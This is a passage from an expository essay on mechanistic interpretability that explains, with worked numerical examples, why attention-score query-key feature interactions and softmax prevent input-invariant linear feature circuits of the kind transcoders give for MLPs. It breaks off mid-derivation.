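# Why Query-Key Interactions in Attention Do Not Reduce to Linear Feature Circuits

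## Features, edges and attention heads: the background

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Most of their work now concerns transformer language models. These models alternate attention layers, which move information between the words of a text, with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each word separately. Researchers often try to describe such a model as a graph. The nodes are features, which are directions in the model's activations that are active on few inputs and often have a readable meaning. Each edge shows how much one feature contributes directly to a later one.

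For MLP layers, researchers can draw this graph so that the edge weights stay the same whatever text the model processes. They have not managed this for attention layers. An attention layer determines which words to draw on by multiplying features at one word (the query side) by features at another (the key side), then normalizing the results so that they add up to a fixed total. Neither operation is a weighted sum of features, and a linear feature circuit contains only weighted sums.

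### The residual stream and its features

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model on which much of this research relies, the vector has 768 entries. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back onto them. The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Writing $x_i$ for the stream at position $i$ as it enters a block of one attention layer and one MLP,

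$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + \sum_{\text{heads } h} \text{head}_h(x)_i + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}}),$$

where $x_i^{\text{mid}}$ is the stream after the attention heads have added their outputs. Layers only ever add, so the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, drew a useful consequence from this. A later layer begins by multiplying the stream by a matrix, and an earlier layer ends by multiplying its result by another, so the product of the two matrices gives a direct connection between the layers, however many others lie between them. They named these products virtual weights.

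The individual entries of the residual stream mean little by themselves, because if we rotated the whole space and every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. The neurons inside an MLP do have fixed axes, but a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them.

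A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing the smearing. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild an activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation, and the penalty pushes most features to zero on any given token. In a hypothetical example from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), an SAE applied to the last word of "Sally threw the ball to me" might return features for personal pronouns, indirect objects and playing sports, each with its own strength.

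Each feature $p$ in such a dictionary has two vectors. The encoder vector $e_p$, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines how strongly the feature activates on an input. The decoder vector $d_p$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is multiplied by the activation $a_p$ and added to the reconstruction.

An SAE describes what a vector contains at one point in the network and leaves open how the network computed it. A transcoder addresses the second matter. It has the same form, but researchers train it to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input:

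$$\text{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Only the left-hand side has changed. The transcoder can then replace the MLP, with far more hidden units than the original but far fewer active at once. Dunefsky and colleagues used dictionaries 32 times as wide as the residual stream, or 24,576 features per layer in GPT-2 small. In one layer of Pythia-410M, a somewhat larger open model, a transcoder with 32,768 features had about 44 active on an average token. To check that the features were readable, the researchers inspected 50 from this transcoder and 50 from a comparable SAE without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the SAE's. This small test covered a single layer, but it gives no sign that transcoder features are less readable than SAE features.

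### The simplest edge, and closure

Take a transcoder feature $p$ in an early layer and a transcoder feature $r$ in a later one, both at the same token. Before its ReLU, feature $r$ has the value

$$h_r = e_r \cdot x + b_r,$$

the pre-activation, where $x$ is the residual stream that the later MLP receives. This stream is a sum of earlier outputs, and the dot product distributes over the sum, so each earlier output makes its own separate contribution to $h_r$. One of those outputs comes from the MLP that contains $p$. Putting the transcoder in its place turns that output into $\sum_p a_p d_p$ plus a constant, and the contribution of the single feature $p$ is

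$$a_p \,(d_p \cdot e_r).$$

This is the simplest feature edge. The first factor depends on the input, because the early feature is strong on some texts and absent on others. The second factor is a dot product of two learned vectors, so it depends only on the parameters. If it equals 0.5, then $p$ adds 2 to the later feature when $p$'s activation is 4, and 0.5 when its activation is 1. An edge is input-invariant if its weight per unit of activation is the same on every input, as it is here. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) calls this edge invariance.

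One can learn something about a feature from the fixed weights, without running the model. Dunefsky and colleagues took a feature in the seventh layer of GPT-2 small and listed the first-layer features with the largest fixed weights into it. One of the top two responded to Eastern European name endings such as "kowski" and "chenko", and the other to English surnames such as "Burnett" and "Hawkins". They concluded that the seventh-layer feature was a general surname feature. An experiment on one sentence containing a Polish name could have shown that the Polish-name feature mattered there, but not that English names feed into the same seventh-layer feature.

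Without a transcoder, the second factor also depends on the input. The usual way to measure an earlier feature's effect on a later one through an ordinary MLP is to multiply the earlier feature's activation by a gradient, the rate at which the later feature changes as the earlier one changes. Because this gradient passes through the MLP's nonlinear neurons, its value changes with everything else in the residual stream, so the measurement holds only for the text it was made on.

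Now collect all the contributions to feature $r$. Leaving attention out for the moment,

$$h_r = b_r + \sum_{p \text{ earlier}} w_{p \to r}\, a_p, \qquad a_r = \text{ReLU}(h_r), \qquad w_{p \to r} = d_p \cdot e_r,$$

with constants and the token's starting vector folded into $b_r$. Feature $r$ in turn adds $a_r d_r$ to the stream, and any feature further up receives this through a weight of exactly the same kind. So the form survives composition: at every depth a feature's pre-activation is a weighted sum of earlier activations, the parameters alone fix the weights, and no term multiplies one activation by another. The literature speaks of linearity and of edge invariance separately and has no single word for the combination. Closure is a reasonable one, since stacking more layers never leads out of the class.

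Ge and colleagues argue that the ReLU in a transcoder is easier to interpret than the nonlinearity in an MLP, even though both consist of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them, because the transcoder's hidden units form an interpretable basis. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and one early feature influences a great many of them. Each neuron changes that influence by an amount that depends on what else is present, and no single change has a meaning we can describe. The ReLU in a transcoder acts on one readable feature at a time. For example, it leaves the surname feature on or off, and a person reading the graph can understand either state.

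The gate limits what follows from closure. Suppose $A$ feeds $B$ with weight 2 and $B$ feeds $C$ with weight 0.5. One more unit of $A$ adds 1 to $C$ if $B$ stays on, and nothing if $B$ is off and stays off. Direct edges are linear at every depth, but indirect effects depend on which intermediate features are active, as Ge and colleagues explicitly concede.

Linear pre-activations also restrict what a feature can compute in one step. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) shows this with addition. Suppose a feature is meant to fire whenever two digits sum to 5, and it has separate input features for the first digit and the second. Its pre-activations on 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as those on 1+3 and 2+4, because both pairs use the same four inputs. If the pre-activations on 1+4 and 2+3 are both positive, at least one of the other two must also be positive, so the feature fires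 on a wrong sum. A general "sum is 5" feature therefore needs an intermediate layer. Ameisen and colleagues found such intermediate features in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they respond to particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

Three qualifications apply even in this favourable case. First, a transcoder only approximates its MLP, and what it misses enters the graph as an uninterpretable error term. Second, transformers rescale the stream before each layer by a factor that depends on the stream itself. Dunefsky and colleagues treat this factor as a constant measured on the input at hand. It multiplies all the edges into a feature equally, so their relative sizes do not change, but the edges are input-invariant only up to that common scale. Third, a fixed weight exists between any two features, including pairs that never occur together.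 When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest weights into a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no evident relation to games. They call this interference, and it means that an input-invariant weight may be exact and still play no part in what the model does.

### Inside an attention head

The operations described so far act at a single position. Attention carries information from one position to another. An attention layer consists of several parallel heads. Each head works in a small subspace of the stream (often 64 or 128 dimensions) and adds its output to the stream independently of the others. For a destination position $i$, one head does the following.

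1. It computes a query from the destination, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and a key from every position it may attend to, $k_j = W_K x_j$. In the models at issue these are position $i$ itself and all positions before it.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key. The result is the attention score, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j$. Most implementations also divide by a constant, which one can absorb into $W_Q$.
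3. It passes the scores through softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by their total: $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}$. The weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one over $j$. They make up the attention pattern.
4. It computes a value from each of those positions, $v_j = W_V x_j$, and averages the values with the pattern as weights: $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
5. It multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds $W_O r_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$.

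Dunefsky and colleagues use "score" for the weight after softmax, while Ge and colleagues use it only for the number before softmax. Ge and colleagues' usage separates the two stages, which cause quite different problems.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices only ever matter in two pairs. Substituting the definitions gives

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad \text{head}(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j,$$

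with $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The query-key (QK) circuit decides which positions the head attends to. The output-value (OV) circuit decides what the head copies from a position once it attends there. No one would run a model with the merged matrices, which are far larger than the originals, but the arithmetic is the same and the division of labour becomes visible.

In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, a head can raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The QK circuit determines how strongly "in" or "at" attends to "keep", and the OV circuit determines which next words "keep" then promotes. Because the OV circuit has no access to whether the destination was "in" or "at", a single head that supports both idioms must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently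 found errors of this type in the weights of their small models.

Suppose now that someone hands over the attention pattern as a table of known numbers. Everything left in the head is matrix multiplication and addition, so the head is linear in its inputs: the output for a sum of inputs is the sum of the outputs. The edge formula carries over with two insertions. If feature $p$ is active at position $j$ and the head attends there from position $i$ with weight $A_{ij}$, then $p$ contributes

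$$a_p \; A_{ij} \; (e_r \cdot W_{OV}\, d_p)$$

to feature $r$ at position $i$. With $A_{ij} = 0.7$, the contribution is simply 0.7 times a number that the parameters fix. Heads in successive layers compose just as well. Their patterns multiply, their OV matrices multiply, and the pair acts like one further head, which Elhage and colleagues term a virtual attention head. In a model without MLPs (and ignoring the rescaling), known patterns make the entire path from the input tokens to the output scores linear.

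An attention head computes its attention pattern afresh on every input, from the same residual streams that supply the values. An earlier component can therefore influence a later head in three ways, which Elhage and colleagues call V-composition when the component's output enters the values, K-composition when it enters the keys, and Q-composition when it enters the queries. With the attention pattern held fixed, V-composition is linear, because applying one linear map after another gives a linear map. K- and Q-composition change where the head attends. They do so through the score $x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$, which multiplies features at position $i$ by features at position $j$.

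*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes attention layers as moving information between positions "conditionally", and the attention pattern sets the condition. That pattern has been hard to explain. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a 2026 conference paper, still starts from the premise that researchers lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token. What happens to the feature edge, and to closure, when the pattern is not given and has to be computed from the features?

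## How the attention score multiplies query features by key features

An attention score depends on the residual streams at the query and key positions, each of which is a sum of features. Multiplying the two sums gives every pair of features, one from each position, a constant weight in the score. Except through bias terms, a single feature's effect on the score depends on the features at the other position.

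### The score as a sum over pairs

A dictionary rebuilds the stream at position $i$ up to an error:

$$x_i = \sum_p a_p^{(i)} d_p + b + \varepsilon_i.$$

The superscript marks the position, $b$ is the dictionary's bias and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the dictionary misses. The stream at position $j$ has the same form, with the same decoder vectors and different activations. Substituting both into $s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$ and multiplying out gives

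$$s_{ij} = \sum_p \sum_q a_p^{(i)} a_q^{(j)} M_{pq} \;+\; \sum_p a_p^{(i)}\, d_p^{\top} W_{QK}\, b \;+\; \sum_q a_q^{(j)}\, b^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_q \;+\; b^{\top} W_{QK}\, b \;+\; E_{ij},$$

$$M_{pq} = d_p^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, d_q.$$

The double sum runs over every pair of a query-side feature $p$ and a key-side feature $q$. The next three terms come from the bias, and $E_{ij}$ contains every term with an error vector on either side.

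The pair coefficient $M_{pq}$ is the amount that the pair adds to the head's score when both features are active at unit strength. It depends only on the two decoder vectors and the head's matrices, so it is the same on every input. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) wrote down an early version of the double sum for a small transformer that they had trained to make legal moves in the board game Othello. Ge and colleagues then applied it to GPT-2 small and called $M_{pq}$ the "quadratic coefficient". Because the coefficients need no data, one can tabulate them without running the model. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) did this for three models of the Gemma and Llama families.

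Kamath and colleagues keep the error term, so their terms add up to the score exactly. Liu and Deng name the error but then use only the reconstruction. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) also leave it out in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. Leaving out the error loses more here than it does for an ordinary edge, because the error on one side multiplies everything on the other. For example, if the features recover nine tenths of the query and nine tenths of the key along the directions this head uses, the feature pairs recover only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of the score.

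### Why a single feature has no edge of its own

As a small example of this consequence, suppose that two query features, *a* and *b*, are both active at strength 1 at one destination in one head. The relevant key features are *c* and *d*. (These letters are feature names, unrelated to the symbols $a_p$ and $d_p$ above.) The pair coefficient is 2 for *a* with *c*, 1 for *b* with *d*, and 0 for every other pair. There are no biases or errors. The destination can attend to three positions, and any key feature present there has strength 1.

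| Position | Key features | From *a*–*c* | From *b*–*d* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *c* and *d* | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | *d* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third position can be the destination itself.

Now add *c* at strength 1 to position 2. The score there rises by 2, from 1 to 3. On another text the destination might have *b* without *a*, and the same addition would then change nothing. With *a* at strength 0.5 it would add 1. In general, the effect of one more unit of key feature $q$ is

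$$\frac{\partial s_{ij}}{\partial a_q^{(j)}} = \sum_p a_p^{(i)} M_{pq} \quad (+\; b^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_q \text{ if there is a bias}),$$

leaving errors aside. This is a sum over whichever query features happen to be active. It can also cancel. If the destination had a further feature whose coefficient with *c* was −2, adding *c* would do nothing even with *a* present. The edge between two transcoder features had a weight that the parameters alone determined, and the corresponding quantity here changes from text to text. The same holds in the other direction, for the effect of a query feature at a given key position.

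In the attention score, the amount a query feature adds per unit of activation depends on the key features, and vice versa. This differs from the conditional effects in transcoder graphs, where a feature's ReLU can block the influence of earlier features. The ReLU acts after the sum, and each earlier feature adds a constant amount per unit to that sum.

Another option is to make each pair a node of the graph, which would make the score linear in its inputs but leave the pair nodes nonlinear in the features. The node "*a* at the destination and *c* at position 1" would have activation 1 × 1 and an edge of constant weight 2 into the score. Its activation is the product of two feature activations, and no weighted sum of *a* and *c*, with or without a ReLU, equals their product at all strengths. Closure therefore fails at the step from features to pairs.

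The attention score is still bilinear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of key features when the destination's features are held constant, and a weighted sum of query features when the key position's features are held constant. For one particular text and destination, this gives a usable list of what each key feature contributes to the score, but the list does not transfer to other texts.

How much each key feature's weight varies depends on the head. If a head's scores came almost entirely from the query-side bias, each key feature would have a nearly constant weight, because the bias is the same for every token. Ge and colleagues describe a head close to this case in the second layer of GPT-2 small. It attends to square brackets whatever the current token is, and they trace this mainly to a bias vector.

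Other heads show the same pattern as the small example. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions an "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". In the heads involved, query-side "Mary" features interact with key-side features for the token after "Mary". Features for the name of an aunt or uncle independently interact across the two positions. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, are weak. Kamath and colleagues call even this picture a drastic simplification and note that other pairs contribute too, including the query-side bias paired with general name features.

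MLPs can also multiply activations. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024) studies MLPs in which each hidden unit is the product of two weighted sums of the input, and it too derives a table of coefficients for pairs of input features from the weights alone. Both factors come from the same vector, so only the sum of the coefficients for ($p$, $q$) and ($q$, $p$) has any effect. An attention head usually compares two different positions, so the order matters. For example, feature *a* at the destination can raise attention to feature *c* at the source without the reverse arrangement having any effect.

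### Dividing credit between two factors

To measure how much each feature contributed to a result, researchers usually multiply its activation by the gradient. Ge and colleagues prove that this method is exact in a linear graph of the kind described earlier, meaning that the contributions of all the starting nodes add up to the activation of the final node.

For the score it adds up to something else. At position 1 of the example, the gradient with respect to *a* is 2, because *c* is active at 1 and the coefficient is 2. So *a* receives credit 2, and by the same reasoning *b* receives 1, *c* receives 2 and *d* receives 1. The total is 6, and the score is 3. This happens for every sum of feature pairs. Writing $S$ for the double sum,

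$$\sum_p a_p^{(i)} \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_p^{(i)}} = S, \qquad \sum_q a_q^{(j)} \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_q^{(j)}} = S.$$

Without bias terms, the credit assigned to the query features sums to the full attention score $S$, as does the credit assigned to the key features, so the total is $2S$. With bias terms, the total credit is no longer a constant multiple of the score, because the method counts the product of a feature and a bias only once, since it contains one activation, and does not count the product of the two biases.

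Deleting features leads to the same problem. Removing *a* from the destination lowers position 1's score by 2, and so does removing *c* from position 1. Removing both still lowers it by only 2, because either removal already eliminates the product. Each feature is necessary for the whole amount, so nothing about the score determines which feature that amount belongs to.

Researchers explaining network predictions encountered this problem before anyone applied feature dictionaries to attention. Layer-wise relevance propagation is a family of methods that pass an output value backward through a network and try to keep the total constant from layer to layer. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) points out that the total stays constant where a layer adds two activations but not where it multiplies them, and fixes this by rescaling the credit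 given to the two factors. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali and colleagues, 2022) shows that gradient times input does not in general preserve the total through an attention head, so an explanation can give some heads too much weight and others too little.

There are several ways to make the total come out right:

- One can split each product in half. AttnLRP, a 2024 method whose rules *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) sets out, gives equal credit to two values that multiply each other, queries and keys included. In the example *a* and *c* would get 1 each, and *b* and *d* would get 0.5 each.
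- One can treat the query as given and assign everything to the key side, so that *c* gets 2 and *d* gets 1. This suits the question of why a destination scored one position above another, because the query is the same for both.
- One can leave the credit with the pairs, 2 for *a*–*c* and 1 for *b*–*d*, and not assign any to single features.
- One can send no credit through the score at all. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists two methods for vision transformers that hold the attention pattern constant and follow only the values.

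Symmetry is almost the only reason to split each pairwise term equally between its query feature and key feature, since a 70 to 30 split would preserve the total just as well. I wouldn't call any of these rules wrong, but a single feature's share of a score means little unless we know which rule produced it. We can calculate the pairwise terms without such a rule because they don't divide the credit between the two features.

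### How many pairs, and how many free numbers

The drawback of working with pairs is that their number grows with the square of the dictionary size, as Friedman and colleagues note. *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Wynroe and Sharkey, 2024) uses small dictionaries of 2,400 query features and 2,400 key features for one layer of GPT-2 small, which still makes 5.76 million pairs. Each of the layer's 12 heads has its own coefficient for every pair, so the full table has about 69 million entries.

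Larger dictionaries make this much worse. With the 24,576 features per layer that Dunefsky and colleagues used for their transcoders, a table for one layer's heads would have more than 7 billion entries. If a separate dictionary is trained on the output of every attention and MLP layer, as Ge and colleagues did, the stream entering the eleventh layer is a sum over 21 dictionaries, including the one for the token embeddings. Each head then needs 441 tables, one for each combination of a query-side and a key-side dictionary.

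On any one text, most of these entries are multiplied by zero. Wynroe and Sharkey's dictionaries had between 14 and 20 features active at a time, so a single score involves roughly 200 to 400 pairs rather than millions. That is still a long list to read for one head and two positions.

The coefficients are also far from independent. A head maps each query feature to a short vector $W_Q d_p$ and each key feature to a short vector $W_K d_q$, and the pair coefficient is the dot product of the two. In GPT-2 small these vectors have 64 entries, so for one head, about 307,000 numbers (64 for each of 2,400 query features and 2,400 key features) determine the entire table of 5.76 million coefficients. As a matrix, the table has rank at most 64, the head dimension.

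The limit has consequences for what a head can do. The example needs coefficients of 2 for *a*–*c*, 1 for *b*–*d*, and 0 for *a*–*d* and *b*–*c*, which is a table of rank 2. Suppose the head had only one dimension. Each feature would become a single number, and each coefficient a product of two numbers, $M_{pq} = u_p v_q$. Then

$$M_{ad}\, M_{bc} = u_a v_d\, u_b v_c = M_{ac}\, M_{bd} = 2,$$

so neither of the unwanted coefficients could be zero. If both were $\sqrt{2}$, for example, position 1 would score about 5.83 and position 2 about 2.41. A head with 64 dimensions can keep 64 such pairs perfectly separate. Beyond that it has to accept some cross terms, although it can keep many of them small by using vectors that are nearly at right angles.

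In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee and colleagues observed this in attention heads they trained on a retrieval task. The head received 16 candidate vectors, each encoding two hidden variables and a label, and a selector vector that shared its hidden variables with one candidate. It had to retrieve that candidate's label. Lee and colleagues varied the total number of components in the two variables, using head dimensions of 8 and 16. When the total was no larger than the head dimension, the table of interactions was close to diagonal, meaning that each query component interacted almost only with its key counterpart. When the total was larger, off-diagonal entries appeared. They think softmax probably makes these entries tolerable, because the highest score takes most of the attention and small errors in the others hardly matter. They leave open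 how often such off-diagonal interactions occur in real language models.

If unrelated features often have nonzero coefficients, many of the coefficients in a large table are by-products of compression. Wynroe and Sharkey expected this, since most query features should be irrelevant to most key features for most heads, even though their vectors are not exactly at right angles and their coefficients are not exactly zero. Ameisen and colleagues found the same interference in ordinary feature edges, and here it affects query-key pairs.

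### Biases, normalisation and position

Real attention layers differ from the plain formula in three respects, and these matter to different degrees.

Biases are the easiest to handle. Besides the dictionary's bias, some models add a constant vector to every query and every key. Elhage and colleagues absorb such constants by giving the residual stream one extra entry that always equals 1, and Pearce and colleagues do the same for their MLPs. A bias then behaves like a feature that is active at every token with strength 1, and it has pair coefficients like any other feature. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* (Franco, 2026) absorbs biases by shifting the token vectors instead. This requires query and key matrices that are stably invertible on their own subspace, a condition Franco reports is met in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

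Normalisation does more damage. Before the head computes its queries and keys, the model subtracts the stream's average, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Elhage and colleagues showed that everything except the division folds into the neighbouring weights. With standard deviations $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ at the two positions, the feature-pair part of the score becomes

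$$\frac{1}{\sigma_i\, \sigma_j} \sum_p \sum_q a_p^{(i)} a_q^{(j)} M_{pq}.$$

For an edge into a transcoder feature, the division preserved the relative sizes of all incoming edges. Here, dividing by $\sigma_i$ likewise preserves the relative sizes of one destination's scores, but $\sigma_j$ differs between the positions that compete for attention and depends on the features themselves. If adding *c* to position 2 raises the standard deviation there from 1 to 1.1, the new score is 3/1.1, or about 2.73, so *c* has added 1.73 instead of 2. The contribution of *b*–*d* has fallen from 1 to 0.91, though neither *b* nor *d* has changed.

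Kamath and colleagues linearise the normalisation layer before they compute the terms, and He and colleagues also treat it as approximately linear. Liu and Deng use no text, so they have no standard deviation to measure and instead normalise each feature's vector separately. They acknowledge that this is an approximation. In 128 heads of Gemma-2-9B, they compared the resulting feature rankings with rankings made without normalisation, and the average rank correlations per layer were between 0.88 and 0.99. This is reassuring about their rankings, but neither version includes the scale that the model applies to a real text, so the comparison cannot show how far the true scores differ from both.

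Position changes the coefficient itself. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the residual stream at the start, so position enters the expansion as one more component that can pair with the others. Many later models use rotary position embeddings instead, which leave the stream alone and rotate the query and key vectors by angles proportional to their positions. In the dot product only the difference between the two rotations remains. As *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) writes it, the score is $q_i^{\top} R_{i-j}\, k_j$, where $R_{i-j}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions and on nothing else. The pair coefficient becomes

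$$M_{pq}(i-j) = (W_Q d_p)^{\top}\, R_{i-j}\, (W_K d_q).$$

Each pair of features now has a coefficient for every distance. The rotation turns each pair of dimensions at a different speed, so the coefficient is a sum of waves that vary with distance. For example, with a single pair of dimensions that turns by 60 degrees per token, a coefficient of 2 at distance 0 becomes 1 at distance 1, −1 at distance 2 and −2 at distance 3. The same two features therefore raise the attention score when they are close together and lower it when they are a few tokens apart. The coefficient still does not depend on which other features are active, but reading it off the weights requires specifying a distance.

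Kamath and colleagues describe their method for attention without rotary embeddings and expect the basic idea to extend to the common variants. Franco's reformulation keeps one constant matrix per head even with rotary embeddings, by applying a position-dependent transformation to each token's vector before the matrix acts on it. This is convenient for computation because one analysis of the matrix covers all distances between tokens, but the feature directions now vary with position.

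## How softmax makes every position depend on the others

An attention head uses softmax to turn its scores into weights. Each weight depends on all the scores for the same destination position, so changing a feature at one position can change how much the head attends to another, even if nothing at that other position has changed. This dependence is separate from the multiplication of query features by key features, and it would remain even if every score were a weighted sum of features.

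### The derivative of the attention pattern

For a single destination, we can drop the index $i$ from the softmax formula:

$$A_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}.$$

The three positions in the running example had scores of 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which total 23.80, and dividing by the total gives weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding the key feature *c* to position 2 raised its score from 1 to 3. Its exponential rises to 20.09 and the total to 41.17, so the weight on position 1 falls from 0.84 to 0.49, even though position 1 has the same features and the same score of 3 as before.

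Differentiating the formula gives the response of any weight to any score:

$$\frac{\partial A_j}{\partial s_k} = A_j\,(\mathbb{1}[j=k] - A_k),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[j=k]$ is 1 if $j$ and $k$ are the same position and 0 otherwise. A weight rises with its own score at the rate $A_j(1-A_j)$ and falls with another position's score at the rate $A_j A_k$. With scores of 3, 1 and 0, the weight on position 1 changes by 0.132 per unit of its own score, by −0.096 per unit of the score at position 2, and by −0.035 per unit of the score at position 3.

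These rates hold only for small changes. Multiplying −0.096 by the increase of 2 in position 2's score predicts that the weight on position 1 will fall by 0.19, but it actually falls by 0.36. As position 2 gains weight, the weight on position 1 becomes more sensitive to position 2's score, and the rate reaches −0.24 when the two scores are equal.

The chain rule combines this derivative with the one for the score. Leaving biases and errors aside, one more unit of key feature $q$ at position $k$ changes the weight on position $j$ at the rate

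$$\frac{\partial A_j}{\partial a_q^{(k)}} = A_j\,(\mathbb{1}[j=k] - A_k)\sum_p a_p^{(i)} M_{pq}.$$

The pair coefficients $M_{pq}$ are the only constants here that come from the parameters. The sum also depends on which features are active at the destination, and the factor multiplying it depends on the scores at every position.

*Krause Synchronization Transformers* (Liu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as competition among all tokens for influence at every layer. After splitting the scores of their Othello model into feature pairs, He and colleagues listed the effect as a limitation of their method. They could explain each score by itself but not the scores' relative strength.

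### Saturation and irrelevant variation

When one score is far above the rest, changing any of the scores hardly changes the pattern. With scores of 10, 1 and 0, position 1 has a weight of 0.99983. Raising its score to 12 increases the weight by less than 0.0002, because the weight is already close to its maximum of 1. Adding *c* to position 2 lowered position 1's weight by 0.36 in the earlier example, but lowers it by only 0.0008 here. The feature adds 2 to position 2's score in both cases, but its effect on position 1's weight is about 450 times smaller here.

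*Logicbreaks* (2024), a paper on subverting rule-based inference, gives a general bound on attention weights. If the highest of $N$ scores exceeds the second highest by $g$, then the weight on the highest-scoring position is within $N e^{-g}$ of 1, and every other weight is within $N e^{-g}$ of 0. For three positions and a gap of 9, the bound is about 0.0004.

Much of the variation in scores therefore does not affect where the head attends. If the score at position 3 drops from 0 to −5 while the others stay at 10 and 1, no weight changes by as much as 0.0001. Wynroe and Sharkey use the term "attention-irrelevant variance" for variation among low scores, which softmax turns into weights near zero. They infer that most of the variability in queries and keys does not matter for the model's later behaviour. A method that tries to reproduce queries and keys accurately therefore uses much of its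 capacity on differences that do not affect the attention pattern.

Their evidence for the size of this effect is suggestive. The dictionaries they trained to reproduce attention patterns had 2,400 features each, while the ones they trained to rebuild the queries and keys needed about 16,000 to reproduce the patterns comparably well. They spent little time on the larger dictionaries and thought these were probably badly tuned, so the true gap may be smaller.

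Low scores can matter when there are many of them. Suppose one position scores 10 and 9,999 others score 0. Each of the others gets a negligible weight, but together they get 31 per cent of the attention. If all their scores fell to −2, the weight on the highest-scoring position would rise from 0.69 to 0.94. A feature that slightly lowers the score of every ordinary token in a long text can therefore change the attention pattern substantially, even though its effect at each position looks like noise.

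A saturated pattern can still change if the scores move far enough. If the scores again start at 10, 1 and 0, raising the score at position 2 to 6 leaves position 1 with a weight of 0.98. At a score of 10 the two positions share the attention equally, and at 12 the weight on position 1 falls to 0.12. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, call this kind of switch circuit collapse. In their analysis, an unrelated feature can rescale the scores through normalisation and make a head that attends to one token switch to another. In models they trained on addition, artificial changes of up to 10 per cent in vector lengths caused a collapse about 1 per cent of the time. They did not show how often real features cause a collapse.

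Ranking feature pairs by their contribution to a position's score therefore does not rank them by their influence on attention. The largest contribution may have little effect because the position's score is already far above the others. A pair that determines where attention goes may contribute to a different position's score, and so be missing from the ranking for the position of interest.

### What the differences between scores preserve

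Softmax discards the overall level of the scores. Adding the same constant to every score multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Scores of 103, 101 and 100 produce the same attention pattern as 3, 1 and 0.

For this reason, some terms in the expanded score have no effect. The product of a query feature and a key-side bias is the same at every position, as is the product of the two biases, so each shifts all the scores equally and softmax cancels it. Products of the query-side bias with key features differ between positions, so they still affect attention. This is why the GPT-2 head that attends to square brackets can rely mainly on a bias. Menary and colleagues omit query and key biases from their analysis because softmax cancels some of the resulting terms and constant directions in the residual stream can reproduce the rest.

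A bias that the model adds to its keys after normalisation cancels exactly if there are no rotary embeddings. Rotary embeddings make the bias term depend on the distance between the query and the key. A dictionary's bias cancels only approximately, because normalisation divides it by a standard deviation that varies between positions.

Comparisons between two positions survive softmax intact. Dividing one weight by another removes the shared denominator, and taking the logarithm gives

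$$\log\frac{A_j}{A_k} = s_j - s_k = x_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\,(x_j - x_k).$$

This expression is still bilinear, with the key replaced by a difference between two keys. Leaving out biases and errors, it expands into feature pairs in the same way as a score:

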